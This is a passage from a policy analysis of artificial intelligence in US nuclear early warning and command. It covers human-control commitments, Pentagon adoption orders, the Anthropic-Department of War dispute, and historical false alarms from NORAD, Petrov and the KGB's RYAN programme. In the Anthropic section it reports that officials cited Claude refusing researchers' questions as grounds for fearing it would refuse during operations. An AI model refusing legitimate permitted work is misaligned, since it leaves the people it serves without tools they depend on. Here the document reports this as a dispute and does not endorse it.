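There are four main American commitments, two of them shared with China. They differ in form and in which steps they cover.

| Commitment | Form | What must stay human | Early warning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy of one administration | Actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop nuclear use | Partly covered by the word "informing" |
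| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Statement of policy in an act of Congress | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Congress welcomes some AI in early-warning networks |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Matching sentences in two governments' summaries of a meeting | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Spoken account by the US treasury secretary | Major military actions | Not mentioned |

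The 2022 review is the broadest on nuclear matters. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the review's sentence on AI appears in a paragraph about unintended nuclear escalation. Also in 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised in a United Nations paper to keep human control over actions that inform or execute nuclear decisions. Horowitz cites the paper as a promise about AI, but Shanahan points out that it never mentions AI. The first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI had similar language, but the published version, which some sixty countries have endorsed, doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

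Congress was more permissive in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, which stated that AI could strengthen "the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks". Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning. That reading is reasonable, although "security" might mean only protection against hackers. Congress also declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and listed three: how weapons function, how crews validate messages from their commanders, and the principle that people must act to execute a president's decision. The last safeguard omits the word "informing", so, read literally, it covers only what happens after a president has decided. The section has no penalty or reporting duty.

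The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House said that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over that decision, and an official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to Asia Financial. Vaddi would not call it an agreement and described it as the same sentence in two accounts of a meeting. Neither government agreed to any verification by the other.

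There is less evidence about the November 2026 understanding. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding to CNBC the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He also said that neither side should launch a major operation without a person involved. These are three different rules. The first could apply to each target that Maven proposes, while a government could satisfy the last by having a president approve a war at the outset.

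None of this appeared in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". That wording is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The understanding covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement, but its reported wording doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

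### Has Congress gone further?

Congress may soon turn part of this policy into a ban. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the idea to a bipartisan proposal from 2023. The bill would also set up a repository for data on system failures and near misses. If the repository included warning software, it would give testers evidence they now lack.

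House and Senate negotiators had not released a final bill by early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that they might do so within days, but it was about chip exports and doesn't show whether the launch ban survived. The previous year's act seems to have added little. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, an overview of that act's nuclear provisions, lists none on AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a section of an annual defence bill that allows only federal employees and the armed forces to decide to shoot down incoming missiles. That section isn't about nuclear launch, and its apparent purpose was to stop contractors from running missile defence as a subscription service.

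A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand comes closer to covering missile warning. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would create a class of "high-consequence" uses of AI. Before the military put one into operation, a very senior defence official would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and had fallback procedures, among other conditions. The department would normally have to notify Congress 15 days beforehand. The bill mentions NC3 when it defines the class, but the only uses it requires the class to include are selecting nuclear targets and executing a launch. Missile warning would probably be included only if the defence secretary added it. The Senate committee left out Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI for nuclear targeting.

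### Did anyone have to give anything up?

AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would have considered letting AI decide on a launch. The history of the American policy partly supports this. Chris McGuire, a former official, told ChinaTalk that when he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States renounce AI for nuclear decisions, defence officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. McGuire thinks the sentence got into the review almost because officials had more important things to argue about.

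The agreement with China was harder to reach. Vaddi said the United States worked on it for a couple of years, and McGuire noted that Beijing is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. Perimeter also shows that at least one government has wanted a system close to what a promise of human control rules out. If the second-strike hypothesis is right, such a promise matters most when it comes from an insecure state, and Horowitz expects insecure states to be the least willing to make one. A promise from a secure state may still make it more embarrassing for a later leader to reverse the policy, but outsiders might not find out about the reversal because they can't observe how much autonomy a system has.

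The objection is much stronger for warning. McGuire called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong and expects AI to be hugely useful in early warning and detection. Horowitz's proposed international agreement would let states use AI to recognise attacks as long as a person controlled the launch. Apart from the word "informing" in the 2022 review, American leaders have hardly restricted AI in missile warning, and Congress has encouraged some of it. Politics therefore explains why a president would still order a launch, but not why warning crews still work mostly with fixed-rule software. The shortage of data and the incentives of officials explain that better. An official who isn't sure what "informing" covers might leave a system unchanged to be safe, though there is no public evidence of how often this happens.

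The four commitments also place few limits on using AI to advise leaders. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. All of the commitments allow this. Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI, such as a language model, has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options, but none of the commitments requires anyone to tell the president.

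## What overrides institutional caution?

Scarce data and cautious officials keep AI out of warning until someone more powerful insists on it. Since 2025, the pressure to adopt AI has come from the president and the defence secretary, fear of China, a war, and companies selling AI models. Most of that pressure has been to use AI in weapons, targeting and office work. Some has reached strategic warning analysts, but little has visibly reached the crews who watch for missile launches.

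### Orders from above

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told the Department of Defense to list priority "workflows" for automation and to hand each one over to AI permanently, as soon as practicable, once AI proved able to do it. Breaking Defense noted that the military uses "workflow" for war planning as well as paperwork, so the term could cover how analysts review indicators. The plan's best-known proposal for the department was a virtual proving ground for AI, which made the headline of DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025).

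Later orders were more specific. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior staff to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also binds the intelligence agencies. In September Hegseth started Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

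| Order | What officials must do | Deadlines and waivers |
|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, July 2025 | List work to automate; plan a proving ground | No deadlines for the department |
| Strategy, January 2026 | Install new commercial models, open up data, run seven showcase projects | New models within 30 days of public release; first demonstrations within six months; a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute |
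| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Update the directive on autonomous weapons, buy AI faster, share data and models between agencies | 90 or 120 days for most tasks; exceptions of up to a year for contracts with suppliers that break the policy |
| Project Agincourt, September 2026 | Plan the new command | 1 October 2027 |

The public texts of the January strategy and the June memorandum don't mention warning or nuclear weapons, and neither does the part of the Action Plan about the department. But the strategy has a classified annex and Trump ordered one for the memorandum, so either subject might appear in those annexes.

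The strongest push has clearly been for weapons. Under Project Agincourt, the Army has six priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028, and only one of them, reconnaissance, is close to warning. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had added nearer deadlines. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a targeting doctrine revised in April describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The Pentagon responded that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions.

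Strategic warning benefits from some of these orders because many of its analysts work for the department. Hegseth ordered that staff get leading models at every level of classification. Officials who refuse a data request from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) must justify the refusal within seven days. Intelligence data must get similar treatment. If staff obey, this would reduce the hoarding that has kept evidence apart. Project Grant, a showcase effort, aims to replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with pressure whose results officials can interpret. That would require judging how an adversary reacts, which is close to what warning analysts do.

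The orders also expose officials to blame for refusing a system. In the earlier illustration, an official who got one unit of credit for success and 50 of blame for failure wanted a 98% chance that a system would work. If refusing it brought 25 units of blame, the threshold would fall to (50 − 25) / (1 + 50), or about 49%, and the official might approve a system that was more likely to fail than to work. But Hegseth also told the CDAO to base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their mission. An excellent warning tool could score poorly on that measure, because a good warning of an invasion might come once in ten years, while staff may use a summarising tool every day.

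Missile-warning crews follow a STRATCOM instruction, which is not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive parts of it, though there is no public sign that it has. The June memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its associated guidance, a change that drew less notice. A framework published with Biden's memorandum had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. That ban was one of the few written rules that arguably covered warning.

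Some caution has survived. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software. This requirement matters for early warning because a programmer could use AI to rewrite the fixed rules of a missile-warning system, even if the system itself uses no machine learning.

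### Fewer testers

In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its independent testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%, according to Steckler. The office oversees the realistic field tests that the law still requires. Its work has included missile-warning satellites, so the cut affects early-warning systems more directly than most of the orders do.

Two former directors of testing warned that the armed forces might end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". The effect on the speed of adoption is less certain. Fewer testers will find fewer faults, which removes some delays, but an official who approves a system without an independent verdict has nobody to share the blame with. Steckler thinks that gutting the office could also discourage adoption, because soldiers won't use equipment they don't trust. In June 2026 Trump ordered standard methods for testing AI and,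 if Congress provides the money, a test range, but people will still be needed to run the tests.

### Fear that a rival won't wait

Two states may both prefer careful adoption and still rush. Suppose each scores the possible outcomes like this, with higher numbers better:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| The state is careful | 4 | 0 |
| The state hurries | 3 | 2 |

Both governments would rather be careful together (a score of 4) than hurry together (a score of 2). But if q is the chance that the rival will be careful, caution has an expected score of 4q and hurrying has one of 3q + 2(1 − q), so caution is better only when q is above two thirds. A government that thought its rival was 60% likely to be careful would hurry, and so would the rival if it reasoned the same way. This could happen even if neither wanted an advantage. Convincing evidence that the other side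 was waiting would be enough to stop them from hurrying.

The 0 in the table is the score for a state that loses battles because its opponent finds targets faster. But a rival doesn't get better at attacking by recognising a missile launch ten seconds sooner, so a state that stays careful about missile warning might still score 3. If the other numbers stay the same, caution is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Software that a rival rushed into use could still raise a false alarm and start a war, but a state wouldn't prevent that by rushing its own.

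The exception is software that finds mobile launchers or submarines. One side may call it warning, but the other sees a threat to its second-strike capability, so the competition becomes zero-sum again. This may be one reason militaries and intelligence services have adopted AI faster for work done before a launch.

American officials mostly discuss the race in general terms. The Cipher Brief (2026) reports that the intelligence agencies' threat assessment in March said China was the most capable competitor in AI and aimed to displace the United States as leader by 2030. The same article puts open Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones, but calls this lead effectively meaningless for war because armed forces take years to absorb AI. If so, the 30-day deadline for new models won't gain the United States much either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon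 Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* likewise expects adoption to decide the race, but rejects the idea that the Pentagon must choose between speed and responsible use.

### The bomber and missile gaps

An agency that assesses a rival's lead may also gain money or influence if it judges that lead to be large. In 1955 the Soviet Union displayed its new Bison bomber at an air show in Moscow, reportedly flying the same aircraft past more than once. American intelligence then forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range bombers by about 1960. The US Air Force, which supplied much of the analysis, wanted more bombers, and in 1956 Congress added about $900 million to its budget. Photographs from U-2 spy planes soon cast doubt on the forecast, and the Soviet Union never built a fleet of that size.

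The missile gap followed the launch of Sputnik in 1957. In the National Intelligence Estimate of June 1961, which pooled the agencies' judgements, the Air Force thought the Soviet Union already had about 120 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, thought there were only a few. By September, satellite photographs had helped bring the main estimate down to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

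The Air Force did not necessarily lie. Before the satellites, analysts had photographs of only part of the Soviet Union, and each service may have resolved its doubts in the way that suited it. The fear also had some basis, because the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did.

An AI office whose budget depends on fear of China may have a similar bias. Its mistakes could also last longer, because satellite images can show the number of launchers but not how well Chinese officers use software. China's military has the same difficulty judging American claims about Maven.

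The fear of Soviet missiles sped up early warning. Within months of Sputnik, the Department of Defense approved the radar network that began scanning for ballistic missiles in the early 1960s. People feared a surprise attack, and radar was an obvious answer. The fear of falling behind in AI doesn't suggest any particular use, so money tends to go to the uses where results are easiest to show.

### War

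Steckler argues that a total war against a power like China would remove most barriers to military AI. Political obstacles would be among the first to disappear, and approvals would speed up, as they did when Washington set up the War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor. Officers attached to familiar methods would resist at first and then give in, as Ukrainian leaders did with small piloted drones.

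Integration would still take time, because forces would have to rewrite doctrine, train people and connect the new systems to the old ones. In May 2023 the United States agreed that Ukraine could have F-16 fighters, which had already flown for decades. The first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months, and had some crashes, before it could use them consistently. Rushing can also make weapons unreliable. In the Second World War, the B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and the United States lost more of them to engine problems than to the enemy. Steckler concludes that a major war might leave too little time for the changes that AI requires.

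The war with Iran was much smaller, but it fits this account. Maven spread quickly, but military staffs already had it, and Steckler found that it didn't change how America fights. The new targeting doctrine came out during the war, but a Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that it came from a multiyear process. The war also didn't end a dispute between the department and the company that supplied one of Maven's language models.

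There is no public sign that the war brought AI into missile warning. A long regional war could help developers build such systems, because every missile launch gives them a recorded example with a known outcome. But they would learn little from regional missiles about how a nuclear attack on the United States might look. A nuclear attack would leave no time to install new software, so any rush to adopt AI would have to come in the crisis beforehand, when a false alarm is most convincing.

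### What suppliers want and what they refuse

Companies gain when the military adopts AI. Venture capitalists put nearly $50 billion into defence technology in 2025, up from $7 billion a year a decade earlier, according to Steckler. A rule that favours models less than a month old helps suppliers who release new models often. Sellers also take part in the debate about urgency. Two of the four specialists whom The Cipher Brief interviewed about the race with China work for security companies. One of those two, however, said that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was the gap between a prototype and something people trust.

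Suppliers can also refuse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The project continued with other companies, and in 2025 Google dropped its ban on weapons work.

A more serious dispute came to a head in February 2026. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models were running on the government's classified networks. The company prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But Hegseth's January strategy had required officials to add "any lawful use" wording to every AI services contract within 180 days.

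Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's side of the dispute on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Claude was already doing intelligence analysis, among other work, for the department. He also wrote that the department would now contract only with companies that accepted any lawful use and removed the two safeguards. It had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force the change under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

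The department held that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced Anthropic's supply chain designation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that a letter of 4 March had confirmed the designation and that the company would go to court. Trump's June memorandum applied the principle more generally, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

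The department had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August a district judge in California called the designation under the first law "illegal and baseless" and found it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought this law required no hostile motive, only a reasonable fear among officials that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The officials' evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California judge, by contrast, thought the department had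 misunderstood how the technology works.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to it. The government has not been consistent during the dispute. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* cites reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

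Neither of Anthropic's restrictions concerned warning, and neither side had objected to using Claude for it. Any warning analyst who relied on Claude would still have lost it when the department began removing it from its systems.

The appeals court's concern is very relevant to warning, because if a model stopped answering in a crisis, analysts would lose it when they most needed it, however good the supplier's reasons. Replacing it in a hurry would also be risky, because another model may give a different estimate from the same evidence. The June memorandum directs agencies to buy from several suppliers. This helps with warning only if the agency has already tested the second model on the same task, or has kept its analysts in practice at working without a model.

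### When an accident sets adoption back

Whether an accident reverses adoption depends partly on whether the military has an alternative. The US Navy had other aircraft when it gave up the Fire Scout. The wartime air force kept flying the B-29 despite its engine problems because no other American bomber had the range to reach Japan from the Pacific islands.

The strike on the school in Minab hasn't slowed the use of AI in targeting. The Pentagon opened an investigation, and the April doctrine has new material on reducing civilian harm, but it also includes a forecast of more autonomy. Use of Maven kept growing. Officials can blame old intelligence or a human decision instead of the software, and commanders in the middle of a campaign are reluctant to return to a slower method.

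A public failure in warning would probably cause a sharper retreat. If a false alarm from a learning system made headlines and doubled the blame for failure from 50 units to 100, while the blame for refusing stayed at 25, the official's threshold would rise from 49% to about 74%. Thresholds might rise at other agencies too, even for tools that only translate or sort reports. Withdrawing those tools could lead analysts to miss a real attack.

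Agencies might also keep relying on AI when they need to pull back. If the false alarm stayed secret, officials at other agencies would have no reason to reconsider similar software. An agency that had followed the Action Plan and moved the work to AI permanently might be unable to go back, because it had scrapped the old software and lost the people who understood it.

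## What do past false alarms and missed attacks show?

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning computers gave several false reports of nuclear attack, and each time people caught the error. These cases are evidence about the officers and procedures around the computers, which would remain if AI were introduced. They can't show how often a machine-learning system would be wrong, because none of those computers used machine learning.

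### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Most alarms never reached senior officers. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, collected data from all the satellites and radars and sent its analysis to three other command posts. When something looked odd, the duty officers discussed it on a conference call. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine calls between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in that time led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. Nobody had ever convened the highest-level conference, which brings in the president. Duty officers therefore had a lot of practice at dismissing alarms.

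A much more convincing false alarm came on 9 November 1979. NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, because test software that simulated an attack had got into the live display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter. Brown wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within about a minute at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Both posts received some sensor data directly. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD's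 own assessment took eight minutes.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), written to reassure NATO allies shortly before a decision on new missiles in Europe, mentions the fighters but not the command post. Official accounts may make such incidents look more orderly than they were.

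The false alarms of 1980 came from a test meant to make the warning system more reliable. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's screens got their data by another route and showed no attack, so the people best placed to judge the alarm couldn't see it.

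On 28 May 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. The false alarm on 3 June lasted 33 minutes. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the 3 June alarm from declassified documents that disagree on some details.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
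| 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a first-level conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
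| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD issues a formal "no" |
| 32–33 | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't build up as they would in a real attack, and the posts saw different numbers. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), one display listed 220 missiles as having already landed.

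The Pacific aircraft still took off 11 minutes after NORAD had called the information false, because a threat assessment conference sets off such steps. The senators explained that the duty officer had raised the call to that level to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous and sees no good reason for holding either conference. None of the officers' checklists included the option of declaring that the system couldn't be trusted.

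Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and false attack messages went out again. A software fix designed to catch them didn't work. SAC's crews started their engines a second time, although the command posts now knew the system was producing false messages. SAC took 17 minutes to end the alert.

In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained to Carter why SAC acted so quickly. In the 1950s and 1960s, some bombers stayed in the air carrying nuclear weapons. Better warning let them wait on the ground, but only if crews responded to every indication of an attack, however unlikely. This removed the danger of keeping armed bombers in the air but made the bombers more dependent on the warning computers.

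The correction may also have been slow to reach the White House. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote in a memoir that an assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and was a minute from calling Carter when a third call reported that other sensors showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, when the false alarm did begin at about that hour. If Kimball is right, the command posts already thought the data were false while Brzezinski was preparing to call Carter.

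In both years, the decisive check was to compare what the computer showed with what the sensors showed, which officers could do at once because they had both in front of them. A learning system that merged every sensor into one estimate would prevent that comparison unless its designers kept the separate readings on display. Podvig adds that calling NORAD might not help if the people there didn't know how the software had produced the picture.

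### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Stanislav Petrov had less to compare when a new set of Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. He was commanding the bunker south of Moscow that checked the satellites' warnings, and the system went on to report five launches in all. Forden, Podvig and Postol think sunlight caused the false alarm (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The satellite, the sun and a missile field in Montana had lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The designers had the satellites view the missile fields at a grazing angle to keep out background sunlight.

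The independent check was the ring of ground radars around the Soviet Union, which showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. But the radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites could give perhaps 30, so for roughly the first 15 minutes the radars could not have detected a real attack. Forden and colleagues don't say when Petrov decided. Waiting for the radars would have used up about half the warning time.

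Petrov therefore had to rely on judgement, and concluded that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, with good reason. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that he spent most working days on the system's software, and that the system had entered service before it was fully ready.

This is the best-known case of a person rejecting an automated warning, but it depended on luck. If Petrov's screen had shown hundreds of missiles, as the 1979 test scenario did, he would have lost his main reason for doubt. An officer who knew less about the software might also have believed the alarm. But Petrov's bunker reported to a larger warning centre, and officers there or on the General Staff might have rejected the alarm even if he had believed it.

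The Soviet military investigated Petrov afterwards, and he believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit the equipment had been rushed into service. Officials elsewhere fear blame for approving a bad system, and Petrov's experience suggests that an officer can also be blamed for correctly ignoring its warning. The engineers did learn from the alarm. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections.

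### RYAN: a warning system that could feed fear

Meanwhile, the KGB was trying to detect an attack before any missile was launched. Its programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes it as the largest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, said the main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The quoted aim doesn't mention false alarms, and an organisation that gave them no weight would raise the alarm on almost any evidence.

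A KGB catalogue from 1984–85 listed 292 indicators of a coming attack. Many concerned activity around offices in Washington, including the White House car park, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. With a list that long, some indicators will almost always appear even when no attack is coming. Suppose each had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month for innocent reasons, independently of the others. About 15 would appear in an average month, and only about one month in three million would have none.

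*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks in East Berlin between the East German secret police and a KGB delegation under Major General Shapkin. Shapkin warned against being misled by the number of Western military measures. About a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might not set off all the indicators. He wanted the list of indicators cut to steps an attacker could not do without, and preferred evidence of the political decision to attack, from documents or agents.

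By then the KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYAN, 50 of them in a new division created in July 1984. One section of the division was to watch the indicators around the clock, and others were to revise the list, judge whether a crisis was developing and coordinate the work.

The programme also had a computer model, though it is unclear how much anyone relied on it. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes a declassified American report, according to which Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on the model during the war scare of 1983 and the model used over 40,000 weighted elements. No superpower had ever launched a nuclear attack on another, so there were no past cases from which to estimate the weights, and most must have come from analysts' assumptions. The model's numerical results would then have reflected what the KGB already believed.

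Wolf's note casts some doubt on the claim that the leaders depended on a computer model. In August 1984, nine months after the worst of the scare, Shapkin said the KGB still had to arrange real-time processing of RYAN reports, and warned that badly planned computer projects might never be used. The leaders may have had a cruder model before that, or the American report may have exaggerated their dependence.

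Historians also disagree about RYAN's part in the scare, which peaked in November 1983 during NATO's Able Archer exercise. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a presidential advisory board, which concluded that relations may have been on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive found warnings about NATO exercises at the level of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body. But Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues that RYAN probably wasn't central to the November crisis. These findings are compatible, because Soviet leaders could have been frightened for other reasons, such as the American missiles about to arrive in West Germany.

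The programme relied heavily on KGB officers stationed abroad. The most serious charge against it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He later said that because Moscow demanded alarming reports, stations sent ones they didn't believe, and that Moscow then became more alarmed and demanded more. This is one defector's testimony, and Wolf's note doesn't confirm it, but the note describes conditions in which it could happen. Selected officers had to report on RYAN every month, and their reports went straight to the head of KGB foreign intelligence. An officer who repeatedly found nothing might look lazy, and there was little risk in reporting a full car park. The KGB decided not to show these officers the list of indicators, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language", so it evidently expected some of them to write what headquarters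 wanted to read.

An accurate report can still be worthless as evidence. If officers report a full car park in 90% of the months before an attack and in 90% of ordinary months, the report should not change anyone's estimate of the chance of an attack. Adding up thousands of these reports by computer doesn't solve the problem, and if the computer treats each one as independent evidence of an attack, the total will look like strong proof.

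NORAD's errors lasted minutes because radar data could show that the computer was wrong. RYAN had no such check, since no observation could establish that the Americans were *not* planning an attack. Its monthly summaries of possible indicators continued until at least April 1989. The slow pace gave leaders time to think, but it also allowed a mistaken belief to become entrenched over years. AI for strategic warning would be closer to RYAN than to the missile-warning computers. It would have better software, but there would still be no observation that could prove its warnings wrong.

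### Israel in 1973 and 2023

Warning organisations also miss real attacks. Before October 1973, Israel needed 48 hours to call up its reserves, and it expected that much unmistakable warning of an Egyptian attack. Its analysts judged the danger by a set of assumptions known as "the Concept". Copple describes it as an informal checklist of what Egypt would need before going to war: the ability to strike deep into Israel from the air, and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking back. Egyptian doctrine also called for a war to open with heavy bombing, so Israel's head of military intelligence watched Egypt's airfields. But Egypt had changed its plan, and sent ground forces across the Suez Canal instead.

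Egypt also gave Israel harmless explanations for the preparations Israel could see. It had held yearly exercises near the canal since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts were used to troops arriving each autumn and going home. About a week before the war, Egypt mobilised four divisions of reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October it announced that it had released 20,000 men. Israel's commanders did not understand what was happening until 5 October, and they ordered a partial call-up on the morning of the attack.

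Analysts applied the Concept much as fixed-rule software would, and Egypt surprised them by attacking without meeting the rule's conditions. As with the Soviet missiles in Cuba, a learning system trained on the past would probably have made the same mistake. It might have flagged the unusual amounts of ammunition in this exercise, but somebody would still have had to give that more weight than the pattern of earlier exercises.

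After the 1973 war, an Israeli inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended making more room for dissenting opinions in intelligence analysis. Israel was surprised again in October 2023, although its intelligence services had obtained a Hamas plan for an invasion from Gaza, which they called Jericho Wall. Copple writes that 14 months before the attack, officials in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, dismissed the plan as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". They thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities and that Israel's likely response would deter Hamas.

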